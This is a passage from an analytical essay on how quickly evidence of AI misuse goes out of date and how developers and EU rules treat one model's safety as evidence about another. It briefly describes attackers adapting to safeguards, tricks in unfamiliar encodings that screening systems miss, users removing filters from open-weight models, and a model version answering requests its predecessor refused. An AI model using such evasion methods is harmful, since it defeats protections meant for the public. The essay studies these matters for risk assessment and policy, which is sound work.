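Littlewood and colleagues knew of no one who had put a number on $c$, although people in several industries reason informally in this way. They suggest some ways to arrive at a value. Experience shows that bug fixes improve a program more often than they make it worse, so 0.5 would be a cautious value. If engineers keep the old system and add checks that catch some of its failures, confidence can be high but not complete, because the checks may introduce faults of their own.

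An AI company that adds a filter to an existing model is in much the same position as those engineers, and can reasonably claim high confidence that the result is no worse than before. If the company also puts a new, more capable model behind the filter, it has changed the underlying system too, and that confidence is harder to justify. Even the safeguards may not be as good as the old ones, since an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra answered requests that its predecessor had refused. Users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, which leaves little basis for confidence that a more capable version is no worse.

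### A car in a new season

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, August 2026) applies the conservative method to a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. The paper measures driving in scenarios, each a short sequence of events on the road. Adverse scenarios make up 14 per cent of winter driving and 9 per cent of summer driving, so the paper assumes 90 per cent confidence that summer is no worse. It also assumes 80 per cent confidence, for each season, that the car fails at most once in 10,000 scenarios. It then calculates how confident an assessor can be, in the worst case, that the car fails at most once in 1,000 summer scenarios.

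After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, that confidence is 84.4 per cent. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to about 89.9 per cent. In this example, the 1,000 old winter scenarios replace about 120 new summer ones, an average discount weight of about 0.12.

The benefit also levels off as the number of winter scenarios grows. The assessor's initial beliefs set the limit, including the 10 per cent chance that summer is worse, which more winter driving can't rule out. With a fixed weight of 0.12, by contrast, 100,000 winter scenarios would replace 12,000 summer ones. A fixed weight can therefore be reasonable for a short old record and far too generous for a long one. The same caution applies to AI models that people have used billions of times.

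The figure of 120 comes from a case in which the car stayed the same and only the season changed, with weather and traffic data to support the claim that summer was no worse. The paper leaves changes to the car itself, such as software updates, to future work, so the figure is not an estimate of the weight for AI misuse.

### Attackers adapt

The engineering methods treat the events a system must respond to as random draws from a stable process. Attackers change their methods in response to safeguards, whereas better shutdown software does not make a reactor overheat in new ways. Attackers can also wait for a better model or switch to one with weaker protection.

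A series of failed attempts is weaker evidence when the attempts are not independent. Suppose safeguards stop 1,000 attempts in a row. If the attempts were independent, an analyst could say with 95 per cent confidence that at most 0.3 per cent of future attempts would get through. But if the attackers had all copied the same five tricks, and each trick either works or fails for everyone, the analyst has seen only five independent attempts. The limit is then 45 per cent, and even that applies only if future tricks resemble the old ones. In their 2025 paper, Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work showing that even small departures from independence can greatly change conservative estimates.

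It may not make sense to assign probabilities to the methods attackers will choose. Bedford, Quigley and Walls (2006), in *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design*, make this point about engineering, where designers, users and maintenance staff choose some of the conditions in which a system operates. They suggest describing the range of results across those conditions instead. For safeguards, an analyst could report the failure rate for each known method of attack rather than an average over past attempts. Suppose safeguards always stop four methods but fail against another 60 per cent of the time. The overall failure rate is 12 per cent if attackers use all five equally, but it rises to 60 per cent once they learn which method works and use only that one.

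Defenders adapt too, so an old record can also make a new model look worse than it is. If a developer blocks the method behind the old failures, those failures are weak evidence of how often attackers will succeed next. But a developer can block only the methods it knows about, and attackers have no reason to reveal a new one before they use it. Testers who search for new methods can find some of them before attackers use them, while months without known misuse would not reveal any.

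## How fast misuse evidence goes out of date

A misuse record becomes less relevant when models gain capability or the conditions of use change, not merely because time passes. If developers released nothing for a year, and safeguards, prices, tools and attackers' habits all stayed the same, the record would be as good a guide at the end of the year as at the start. An analyst should therefore judge how out of date a record is by how much models and conditions have changed, and use calendar months only as a rough substitute.

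AI capabilities can improve much more in one period than in another of the same length. METR measures capability by time horizon, the length of software task that a model completes half the time. A task's length is how long a human expert would need to do it. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, recalls that the longest horizon doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025, which works out to a rise of about 30 per cent every 2.5 months. But in the 2.5 months between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the horizon rose from about 5 hours to about 12, or about 140 per cent.

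The record of cyber misuse was just as uneven. Companies described similar small time savings in February 2024 and January 2025, but by November 2025 Anthropic was describing a largely automated spying campaign. Discounting older evidence at a fixed monthly rate would have discounted it too much between the first two dates or too little between the last two.

### How quickly models and their use change

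Leading developers now replace their best models about every three months. Going by the dates Raschka (2026) gives in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Claude Fable 5.1 came out 84 days after Fable 5. Fable 5.2 followed at most 77 days later, since Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists tests of it from November 17.

The length of tasks that AI models can finish is also growing quickly. METR published new measurements on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months, and that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

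METR also studied how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. It estimated that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). If the central estimate is right, a misuse record now goes out of date about twice as fast as it did then. Outsiders can't fully check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

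Progress on real work may be slower than METR's trend suggests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths extrapolated from that trend with those that OpenAI and Google measured in their own research, all at 80 per cent success. The extrapolations are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict. The slower growth matters more here than the gap in length, because a misuse record goes out of date as models' abilities change. It may matter more for biology than for cybersecurity, because a program can check whether a break-in worked, as in METR's tests, while a laboratory project requires a kind of judgement that models are worse at.

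Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by a few months. Raschka measures the lag from the release of the first closed model with at least the same score to the day the open model's weights became public. By this measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 175. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months for task length, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a longer lag for cyber capability. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, models that run on a home computer's graphics card reach similar performance to the best models within a year. Once they do, company records cover only some of the people with that capability.

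There is less evidence about how quickly users move to new models. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily AI use has more than doubled, but that is a count of people, not of the models they choose. Switching seems to vary a lot. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, write that no one used the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work after its release in January 2025, but that the summer of 2026 was a breakout period for open models. By August, one hosting company, Fireworks, was processing over 40 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's service for software developers at the end of March.

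Attackers may switch to new models at a different speed from other users. The avian influenza researcher in Anthropic's report was still using weak models in 2026 because filters blocked the work on stronger ones. When attackers lag like this, we can learn little about a new model's misuse from the first months after its release, even if hundreds of millions of people are using it.

### Cheaper use and better tools

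A misuse record also reflects how much AI help cost at the time. *The plunging price of thought*, an Epoch AI report (Roodman, 2026), estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by about 47 per cent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. In one of its examples, repeated in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026), OpenAI's o3 scored 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science in January 2025, at about 30 cents a question. In mid-2026 GPT-5.6 Luna scored about the same for 0.04 cents a question. At those prices, 10,000 such answers would have cost about $3,000 with o3 and $4 with GPT-5.6 Luna.

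Lower costs let an attacker try more targets and retry more failed steps. When the cost of a given level of performance falls 13-fold a year, it halves about every three months, so the same budget soon pays for twice as many actions. Claude Opus 4.6 did much better on the *Odysseys* web tasks when it could take twice as many actions.

However, the size of the fall depends on which price one measures. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) analysed 21,024 posted prices and found that the price of an unchanged model fell by only about 10 per cent a year. Adjusted for quality, prices fell by about 52 per cent. The price of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning models use more tokens.

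These results are compatible with those of Roodman, who looked for the cheapest way to reach a fixed score. Most of that saving comes from new models that match old ones at a lower price. It helps an attacker who is content with last year's capability and can switch models, but does little for one who always wants the newest model. A misuse record therefore goes out of date faster as evidence about a level of capability than as evidence about a particular model.

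The misuse record of a specific model can also go out of date as tools improve. A model works as an agent through software that gives it tools and returns the results. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes choosing and adjusting this software for each model before measuring it, since a poor choice would make the model look weaker than it is. If someone publishes better software a year after a model's release, attackers can do more with the same model. The supply of computing has also grown. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents rose 4.6-fold in a year. An analyst who dated a record only by model releases would miss both changes.

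### A simple decay formula

One way to turn these changes into a discount weight is to let relevance halve at regular steps:

$$w=0.5^{\,g/h},$$

where $g$ is the capability gained since the record and $h$ is the gain that halves its relevance. Suppose an analyst measures both in doublings of the time horizon, and that one doubling takes 3.6 months.

| Doublings since the record | Months at the current pace | Weight if $h=1$ | Weight if $h=4$ |
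|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 7.2 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 14.4 | 0.06 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 28.8 | 0.004 | 0.25 |

Nobody has measured $h$ for catastrophic misuse. Measuring it would require comparing attack rates across several model generations, and there have been no attacks. The values 1 and 4 are illustrations, and they give results that differ by a factor of eight even for a record from 14 months ago.

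The formula also limits what a long record can be worth. If progress is steady, the total weight of all past months approaches

$$\int_0^\infty 0.5^{\,t/(3.6h)}\,dt=\frac{3.6\,h}{\ln 2},$$

which is about 5 months if $h=1$ and 21 months if $h=4$. Even an endless quiet past would then rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only rates above about 0.6 or 0.14 attacks a month. (Slower progress in earlier years would raise these totals somewhat.)

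A weakness of measuring in doublings is that the same number of doublings can represent different gains. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. An $h$ estimated from early models therefore might not fit later ones. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has equal steps, so benchmarks can show which of two models is better but not by how much.

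Measurement error matters less if it affects old and new models alike, because the formula uses only the ratio of two horizons and a shared error cancels out. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis.

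Errors in a single model's horizon don't cancel. Cotra gives a 95 per cent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's horizon. If Opus 4.5's horizon is exactly 5 hours and $h$ is 1, the weight of an Opus 4.5 record for a claim about Opus 4.6 could be anywhere from 0.94 to 0.08.

### When relevance drops all at once

If there is a capability threshold, the relevance of old misuse records drops suddenly rather than decaying smoothly. The records stay relevant through several generations of models below the threshold, but they provide almost no evidence about the chance of a catastrophe once a model crosses it.

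Suppose an analyst knew that a record had kept 90 per cent of its relevance after four doublings. Fitting the formula to that figure gives $h\approx 26$ and a predicted weight of 0.87 after 5.5 doublings. But if there was a threshold at 5 doublings, the right weight is close to zero. With 100 months of data on older models and 3 on newer ones, and no attacks in any of them, the analyst would claim an upper limit on the attack rate almost as low as if all 103 months counted fully, when only the 3 new months should count. The more relevance the record had kept before the threshold, the larger this error would be.

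The formula can still describe an analyst's uncertainty about where a threshold lies. If every doubling has the same chance of crossing it, $0.5^{g/h}$ is the probability that no model has crossed it yet. With $h=4$, the chance of crossing is 16 per cent per doubling. A weight of 0.5 then means that the old record is equally likely to apply in full or to be worthless.

That is different from counting each old month as half a month. With half weight, 100 old months and 3 new ones, all without incident, make 53 effective months, and the analyst would be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 0.057 a month. But suppose the rate is 0.1 a month beyond the threshold and almost zero before it. If the new model is equally likely to be on either side, three months without incident still leave a 43 per cent chance that its rate is 0.1. A mixture prior avoids this overconfidence because it keeps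 the two cases separate.

### Findings that expire at different speeds

No single $h$ would suit a whole misuse record, since its findings depend on different things.

| Finding | What makes it out of date | Likely useful life |
|---|---|---|
| Who wants to cause mass harm, and why | Wars, new movements, changes in ideology | Years |
| How much a model helps people | More capable models, better tools, more practised users | Months |
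| How well safeguards hold | Any change to the model or its filters, or a newly discovered trick | Until the next change |

The useful lives are judgements. Evidence about motives may last for years, but the number of attempts can change sooner.

Measurements of uplift, meaning how much a model helps attackers beyond the tools they already have, can become too low or too high as they age. A finding that older models gave little help usually understates how much newer models would give. But the other tools available to attackers also improve. Once an open-weight model matches a closed one, attackers would lose much less if the closed model were withdrawn. The closed model's measured uplift over a search engine may still be correct, but it would overstate what the model adds to the tools attackers now have.

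Safeguard test results go out of date fastest. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) tested systems that screen requests to AI models, and called its results "just a snapshot in time" because developers update models so often. Some of the specialised systems recognised known tricks for getting round safeguards but caught almost nothing when a harmful question came in an unfamiliar encoding. A good result can therefore become outdated as soon as someone publishes a new trick, even if the developer has changed nothing.

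### Evidence that arrives late

Most evidence has lost some of its useful life by the time it appears. Active Site ran its laboratory trial of novices in the summer of 2025, but Hong and colleagues did not publish the results until February 2026, and Rodriguez and colleagues' reanalysis followed in November.

GPT-5, one of the newest models in the trial, had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. In the month the trial was published, the longest horizon of any model was about 12 hours, 2.4 doublings above GPT-5's. By the time of the reanalysis it was about a working week, or 4.1 doublings above GPT-5's if a week is 40 hours. With $h=1$, the trial's weight for the best model at the time would have been 0.19 at publication and 0.06 at the reanalysis. With $h=4$, it would have been 0.66 and 0.49. These figures are rough, because METR had changed its set of tasks and because software tasks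 are a poor measure of how much a model helps in a laboratory. The reanalysis was still worth doing because it explained why people had failed, and that explanation can still hold after the success rate is out of date.

Even capability measurements are late and incomplete. METR needs at least one to two weeks to test a model, sometimes takes much longer to publish, and skips some releases. Its public page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as having no result. In May 2026, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. An analyst who needed a value of $g$ for the best models that summer would have had little data to estimate it from.

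A quiet period has a similar problem, because a developer may replace a model before the period is long enough to be strong evidence. Ruling out a rate of even one attack a year would take three quiet years, and a developer that releases a model every 84 days would release about 13 in that time. People keep using an old model after its successor arrives, so its record continues to grow, but the attackers who most want capable help may have switched to the newer model.

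Slow plots make it even harder to separate one model's misuse record from another's. A lone attacker who spent a year trying to make a biological weapon, as Righetti expects a few to do, would see about four new releases. If the attack succeeded, people would probably link it to the newest model, though most of the help might have come from earlier ones. Until then, none of those models would appear to have been seriously misused.

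More common events can provide evidence within 84 days. A company can count fraud attempts, blocked requests and successful bypasses of its safeguards in the first weeks after a release, and compare the counts with those from the same period after the previous model's release.

### Claims with a version and a review date

In November 2026 Zhao proposed that claims about the reliability of an AI service should state what they cover and when they lapse. A claim would name the version of the service, the users and conditions of use, and what counts as a failure. It would also name the version of the measurement method, because a new scoring rule can change the measured failure rate even if the service stays the same. It would set a review date and list the changes that require an earlier reassessment, so that the claim can be renewed rather than serve as "a permanent score attached to a model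 name".

Zhao illustrates this with a customer-service model that answers billing questions. The company accepts a version only if it can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 2.5 per cent of conversations end in a serious failure. Tests put the rate at 1.8 per cent, but the upper confidence limit is 2.9 per cent, so the evidence doesn't support acceptance. That doesn't show the true rate is too high. Similarly, a lapsed claim may still be true, but someone has to support it again.

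A claim about misuse could take a similar form: "With model version 3 and filter version 7, testers using five listed methods got usable help with the listed biological tasks in at most 1 per cent of attempts, as judged by scoring guide 2." The company would review the claim after three months, or sooner if it changed the model, the filters or the way it routes requests. Some events outside the company would also have to trigger a review, such as the publication of a new way round the safeguards, the release of an equally capable open-weight model, or a large fall in the cost of repeated attempts.

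The list of methods matters because Zhao's proposal concerns reliability rather than security. Zhao treats future use as a sample from a pattern that testers can estimate, but warns that attackers who adapt to defences may not follow that pattern. Anyone making the claim would therefore also have to state how hard testers had looked for methods not on the list.

Reassessment doesn't always require a full trial. Zhao suggests light monitoring between larger rounds of testing, which would work well for misuse. Active Site's trial took months to run and publish, and at the current pace of releases, at least one new model would trigger reassessment before the results of such a trial appeared. Between trials, testers could rerun the known tricks after every update and ask each new model the questions on which the last one misled people.

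## Rules for treating one model's safety as evidence about another

In the EU, a developer can sometimes use the accepted safety of one model to justify lighter checks on another. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out the conditions in Appendix 2 of its safety and security chapter. The Code is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Meta.

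The European Commission published the Code on July 10, 2025, and its website still offered that version in September 2026. The Commission says its AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models, will review the Code at least every two years, so a review is due by July 2027.

The safety chapter covers systemic risks, the AI Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. These risks include biological and chemical attacks and large-scale cyberattacks. Developers compare models one risk at a time, so a model can count as similarly safe for cyberattacks but not for biological attacks.

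### Which models can serve as a reference

A safe reference model is an accepted model that a developer compares another model with. A model can qualify after its developer has completed the Code's full risk assessment, judged the model's risks acceptable and sent a report on it to the AI Office. It can also qualify without a full assessment if it was on the market before the Commission published the chapter. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces a statement in which the Code's drafters named OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models then on sale. All three could qualify without a full assessment.

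The developer must also know the reference model well, including its design, capabilities and safeguards. Samwald and colleagues assume that a developer knows its own models this well, and other models too if it has everything it needs to assess them fully, including their parameters. A developer would therefore struggle to use a competitor's closed model as a reference.

Finally, there must be no other reasonable grounds to believe that the reference model's risks are unacceptable. The misuse record matters most for this condition. A serious attack carried out with the model's help could disqualify it as a reference. If the record shows no such attack, the condition remains satisfied.

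For a model from before July 2025, that record of little or no reported misuse may be much of the evidence. Developers have until August 2, 2027 to make models from before August 2025 comply with the AI Act, so a model could serve as a reference before its developer has had to show that it complies. This gap is less serious than it seems, because the reference can be used as evidence only for models that are about as capable or less capable, and people have now used the early models for well over a year.

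### Which models count as similarly safe

A model counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it meets three conditions:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way in which the risk could lead to harm.
2. The model scores no higher than the reference on all relevant benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
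3. The developer knows of no difference, for example in design, capabilities or safeguards, that could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to expect one.

Suppose a developer has fully assessed a model, Alder, for biological risk and offered it to the public for a year. It now wants to release Birch, a smaller, cheaper model, and Cedar, its new flagship. The names and numbers are invented.

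| | Alder (reference) | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving problems in a virology laboratory | 48% | 47% | 66% |
| Planning experiments | 55% | 52% | 73% |
| Designing DNA sequences | 40% | 40% | 58% |
| New way to cause harm | – | None | Can guide a novice after a failed experiment |
| Filters | – | Same as Alder's | Stronger than Alder's |
| Similarly safe? | – | Yes, if nothing else differs | No |

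The developer can use evidence about Alder's safety as evidence about Birch's, but not about Cedar's. Cedar's benchmark scores are clearly higher, so it needs a full assessment rather than the lighter treatment. Its stronger filters might more than make up for its greater ability, but the developer has to make that argument in the full assessment. The developer can still reuse any parts of Alder's assessment that remain appropriate, such as an analysis of how suppliers of synthetic DNA screen their customers.

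Birch could also fail to qualify if the developer published its parameters, because users could then remove the filters and Birch would no longer have the same safeguards as Alder. A much lower price might matter too, because attackers could afford more attempts. Samwald and colleagues list scalability, release strategy and the number of users among the sources of systemic risk.

The benchmark condition needs some margin of error to be workable. If a developer compares two equally capable models on five independent benchmarks, there is only about a 3 per cent chance ($0.5^5$, ignoring ties) that the new one will score no higher on any of them. But on a benchmark of 400 questions, two equally capable models that each get about half the answers right can easily differ by up to 7 percentage points by chance, and a margin wide enough to allow for that could hide a real gain of similar size.

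A developer who dismissed every smaller difference would ignore a gain of 5 points on each of the five benchmarks, even though equally capable models would show an average gain that large only about once in a thousand comparisons. Looking at the benchmarks together is therefore better than excusing each difference separately. The Code also requires a wide enough safety margin for measurement error, so a developer with noisy benchmarks should be slower to call a model similarly safe.

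Much still depends on the developer's judgement about which benchmarks are relevant and which gains are minor. Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) objects that companies' own criteria still partly define compliance and safety. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, from the research organisation GovAI, finds that biological evaluations are hard to compare between companies because methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. That problem is smaller when one developer gives two of its own models the same tests.

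The AI Office can question a developer's choices. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, it sent its first formal requests on August 24, 2026.

### What the developer may skip

The developer of a similarly safe model doesn't have to appoint independent evaluators to test it for that risk, give outside researchers free access to it after release, or publish a summary of its report on the model. If the model is similarly safe for every systemic risk the developer has identified, the developer can also skip the updated reports it would otherwise send to the AI Office every six months for its most capable models.

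The developer must still identify the risks, run the benchmarks, monitor the model after release and report serious incidents. Its report to the AI Office must also explain how both models meet the conditions. METR (2025) published a sample safety framework that companies can adapt, which includes a section on similarly safe models.

The exemptions therefore mainly reduce outside scrutiny, which can catch problems that benchmark scores don't show. A developer that relied on similar benchmark scores and skipped outside testing could miss a lapse like the one SecureBio found in an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, which answered requests that its predecessor had refused.

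A reference model can lose its status, for example if police discover that Alder gave a plotter serious help. The developer then has six months to find another safe reference for Birch or complete everything it had skipped. At the current pace of releases, Birch could keep its lighter treatment while two new generations of models appear.

The developer still can't ignore a known danger during those six months. Under other parts of the Code, the incident would be a reason to update Birch's report within a reasonable time. If Birch's risks were no longer acceptable, the developer would have to act, for example by strengthening safeguards, restricting access or withdrawing the model.

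Under a separate exemption, developers don't have to apply the Code's security measures to a model that is less capable than some open-weight model, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing it. This exemption does not cover the rules on misuse.

### When an assessment stops being valid

A developer must leave a safety margin when it decides that a risk is acceptable, whether or not it uses a reference model. The margin has to allow for capability gains after the assessment, tests that understate what the model can do, and people getting around safeguards. Suppose a developer requires stronger safeguards for any model that can score 60 on a biology test, and its new model scores 52. If better tools have typically added 6 points to earlier models' scores after release, and the test may understate the new model's ability by 4 points, the developer should plan for a score of 62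 and add the safeguards now.

The margin must also reflect how accurate similar assessments were in the past, which is a good use of evidence from older generations. If a developer's tests repeatedly underestimated what older models could do, the developer has reason to leave a wider margin for the next one, even though the older models' misuse record is weak evidence of the new model's abilities.

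In its report to the AI Office, the developer must state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. This is close to Zhao's proposal that claims about an AI service should state when they lapse. Samwald and colleagues also give examples of reasons to update a report:

- One of the stated conditions has occurred.
- The model's capabilities have changed materially, for example through further training, new tools or more computing power per answer.
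- People use the model in materially different ways.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one.
- New findings cast serious doubt on the earlier tests, or much better methods of testing have appeared.

The developer must finish the new assessment before releasing any deliberate change to the model. These triggers suit misuse evidence, which goes out of date when models or conditions change. The six-monthly report is a useful backstop for changes that nobody noticed.

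The example about incidents applies only to models with materially similar capabilities. But harm done with a weaker model is also a warning about a more capable one with the same safeguards. The list contains only examples, so a developer can still act on that warning. Elsewhere, the Code tells developers to study historical incidents when they analyse a risk.

### Triggers in company frameworks and US law

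Companies' own frameworks have used growth in computing power and progress in fine-tuning to decide when new tests are due. Anthropic's October 2024 policy required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power, which counts both the computation used in training and gains from better algorithms. It also required one after six months' worth of improvements from fine-tuning and similar methods. In its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to run new tests after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

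A trigger based on computing power is easy to check, but it misses some of the changes that matter for misuse. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 also covers significant changes in how people can use an existing model, such as letting them fine-tune it or download its parameters, if the old reports no longer reasonably apply. It covers incremental updates too, if they bring unexpectedly large gains in capability. Version 3 of Google DeepMind's framework, from September 2025, calls for further assessment when a new version of a model has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better.

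Meta's February 2025 framework uses a "reference class", a group of comparable models, to predict how a new model will perform. Meta monitors the new model during development and evaluates it further if it shows signs of greater ability than expected. Using older models as a baseline in this way is more modest than treating their safety as proof that the new model is safe.

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 3.4 (2026), relies on Risk Reports that can cover several models. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must approve a report if the decision to proceed rests partly on marginal risk. Arguing that a model adds little to existing risks therefore brings extra oversight under Anthropic's policy, whereas showing that a model is similar to an accepted one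 reduces oversight under the EU Code.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also uses experience with earlier models as evidence about newer ones, but for hidden misalignment (undetected goals or tendencies that the developer did not intend) rather than misuse. Anthropic says this experience suggests that severe, pervasive misalignment of this kind is unlikely in the models it assessed. It also cites three other kinds of evidence, including an assessment of the new models, and lists the possibility of a sudden change with scale among the limitations. A developer could argue about misuse in the same way, using the old record as one part of the case and direct tests of the new model as another.

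US state laws leave more of the timing to developers. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, a developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Frontier models are those trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Large developers must review their safety frameworks at least once a year and explain how they decide whether a modification is substantial.

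New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and review them every year. SB 53 has no equivalent of the EU's "similarly safe" status, so a new frontier model needs its own report even if it is no more capable than the previous one.

### Equivalence in medicine and on the railways

US regulators have long used a similar shortcut for medical devices. A company can sell most medium-risk devices after showing the FDA that they are "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on the market, known as the predicate. The company must show that the new device has the same intended use as the predicate and is as safe and effective, and that any differences in technology don't raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. Devices on sale before May 28, 1976, when Congress created the system, could serve as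 predicates even though the FDA had never reviewed them. The EU Code treats models from before July 2025 in much the same way.

Critics object that companies compare each device with an earlier one, so small differences can accumulate along a chain of approvals. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traced an artificial hip called the ASR XL back through 95 devices over more than five decades. Its maker, DePuy, recalled it in 2010, after about one patient in eight had needed repeat surgery within five years. In 2011 a committee of the US Institute of Medicine recommended replacing the 510(k) process, because showing that a device resembles an older one doesn't establish that either is safe.

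A similar chain could form under the EU Code. A developer can complete the risk assessment for a similarly safe model without outside evaluators, and Appendix 2 does not expressly bar that model from serving as the reference for another. If each model scored 2 points higher than its reference, and the developer called every increase minor, the twelfth model after the original would score 24 points above it. The developer could prevent this by comparing every new model with the last one that outside evaluators had tested.

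French railway law instead requires anyone who builds a new system or changes an existing one to keep overall safety at least equivalent to that of existing systems that provide comparable services. Engineers call this principle GAME, from the French for "globally at least equivalent". It allows the new system to use very different technology from the existing ones.

This rule could in principle allow a much more capable AI model with much stronger safeguards, such as Cedar. But the developer would have to show that the model with its safeguards was no more dangerous, and a small doubt about that can outweigh a long safe record. Railway engineers can estimate risk from accidents and equipment failures that happen often enough to count, but there are no such counts for mass-casualty misuse.

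An overall standard also permits trade-offs. Suppose an old railway line is expected to have three deaths a decade from collisions and two at level crossings. A new line with one from collisions and three at crossings would be safer overall, even though its crossings were more dangerous. Under a similar standard for AI models, developers might offset a greater risk of biological attacks with a smaller risk of cyberattacks. Appendix 2 of the EU Code prevents this by requiring a model to qualify separately for each systemic risk.

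EU railway rules are also stricter than the Code about using older systems as references. Under a 2013 regulation on railway risk assessment, an existing system can serve as a reference only if it has proved acceptably safe in use and would still qualify for approval. A similar condition in the Code would require developers to check models from before July 2025 against current standards before using them as references.

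### Building a new record in stages

When a new model is so capable that its developer can't rely on an older model's record, the developer can build a new record gradually. Samwald and colleagues list staged access as a possible safeguard. A developer can start with vetted users, withhold the model's parameters at first, and expand access as it learns from monitoring.

Anthropic took this approach in 2026. In April it gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations so they could find and fix flaws in their software. In June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

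The restricted stage could show what the model did on real software, where it made mistakes and how skilled people used it. It could show little about how well safeguards would withstand hostile members of the public, because the organisations had been chosen to defend software. By the Code's standards, two uneventful months with Mythos Preview would be a poor reason to call Fable 5 similarly safe, even if their benchmark scores were identical, because the safeguards and the number and kinds of users had changed.

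Evidence from restricted access may also get too little scrutiny. GovAI found that evaluations of biological risk had largely focused on ordinary public release, and that trusted-access programmes received less consistent attention.

As access expands, a developer can learn how well safeguards stop common kinds of misuse. Suppose a million people use a new model for two months, 100 of them try to commit fraud with it, and the safeguards fail to stop 20. The developer can then estimate the failure rate at roughly 13 to 29 per cent. But if one user in a million intends a mass-casualty attack and has a 2 per cent chance of trying in a year, the expected number of attempts in those two months is only about 0.003, so the period would provide almost no evidence about how often people would attempt such attacks.

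Almost any model would go a few months without a catastrophe, so a developer needs a better test for expanding access. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people can misuse a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its safeguards and how developers test them. A developer could wait to expand access until the model's filters stop a stated share of attempts to get round them. Testers can measure that share by attacking the filters.

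Staged release works only while the developer can reverse a step. If the filters fail after general release, a company can limit its model to vetted users again. It can't do so once it has published the parameters, so it needs the evidence from the earlier stages before it publishes them.
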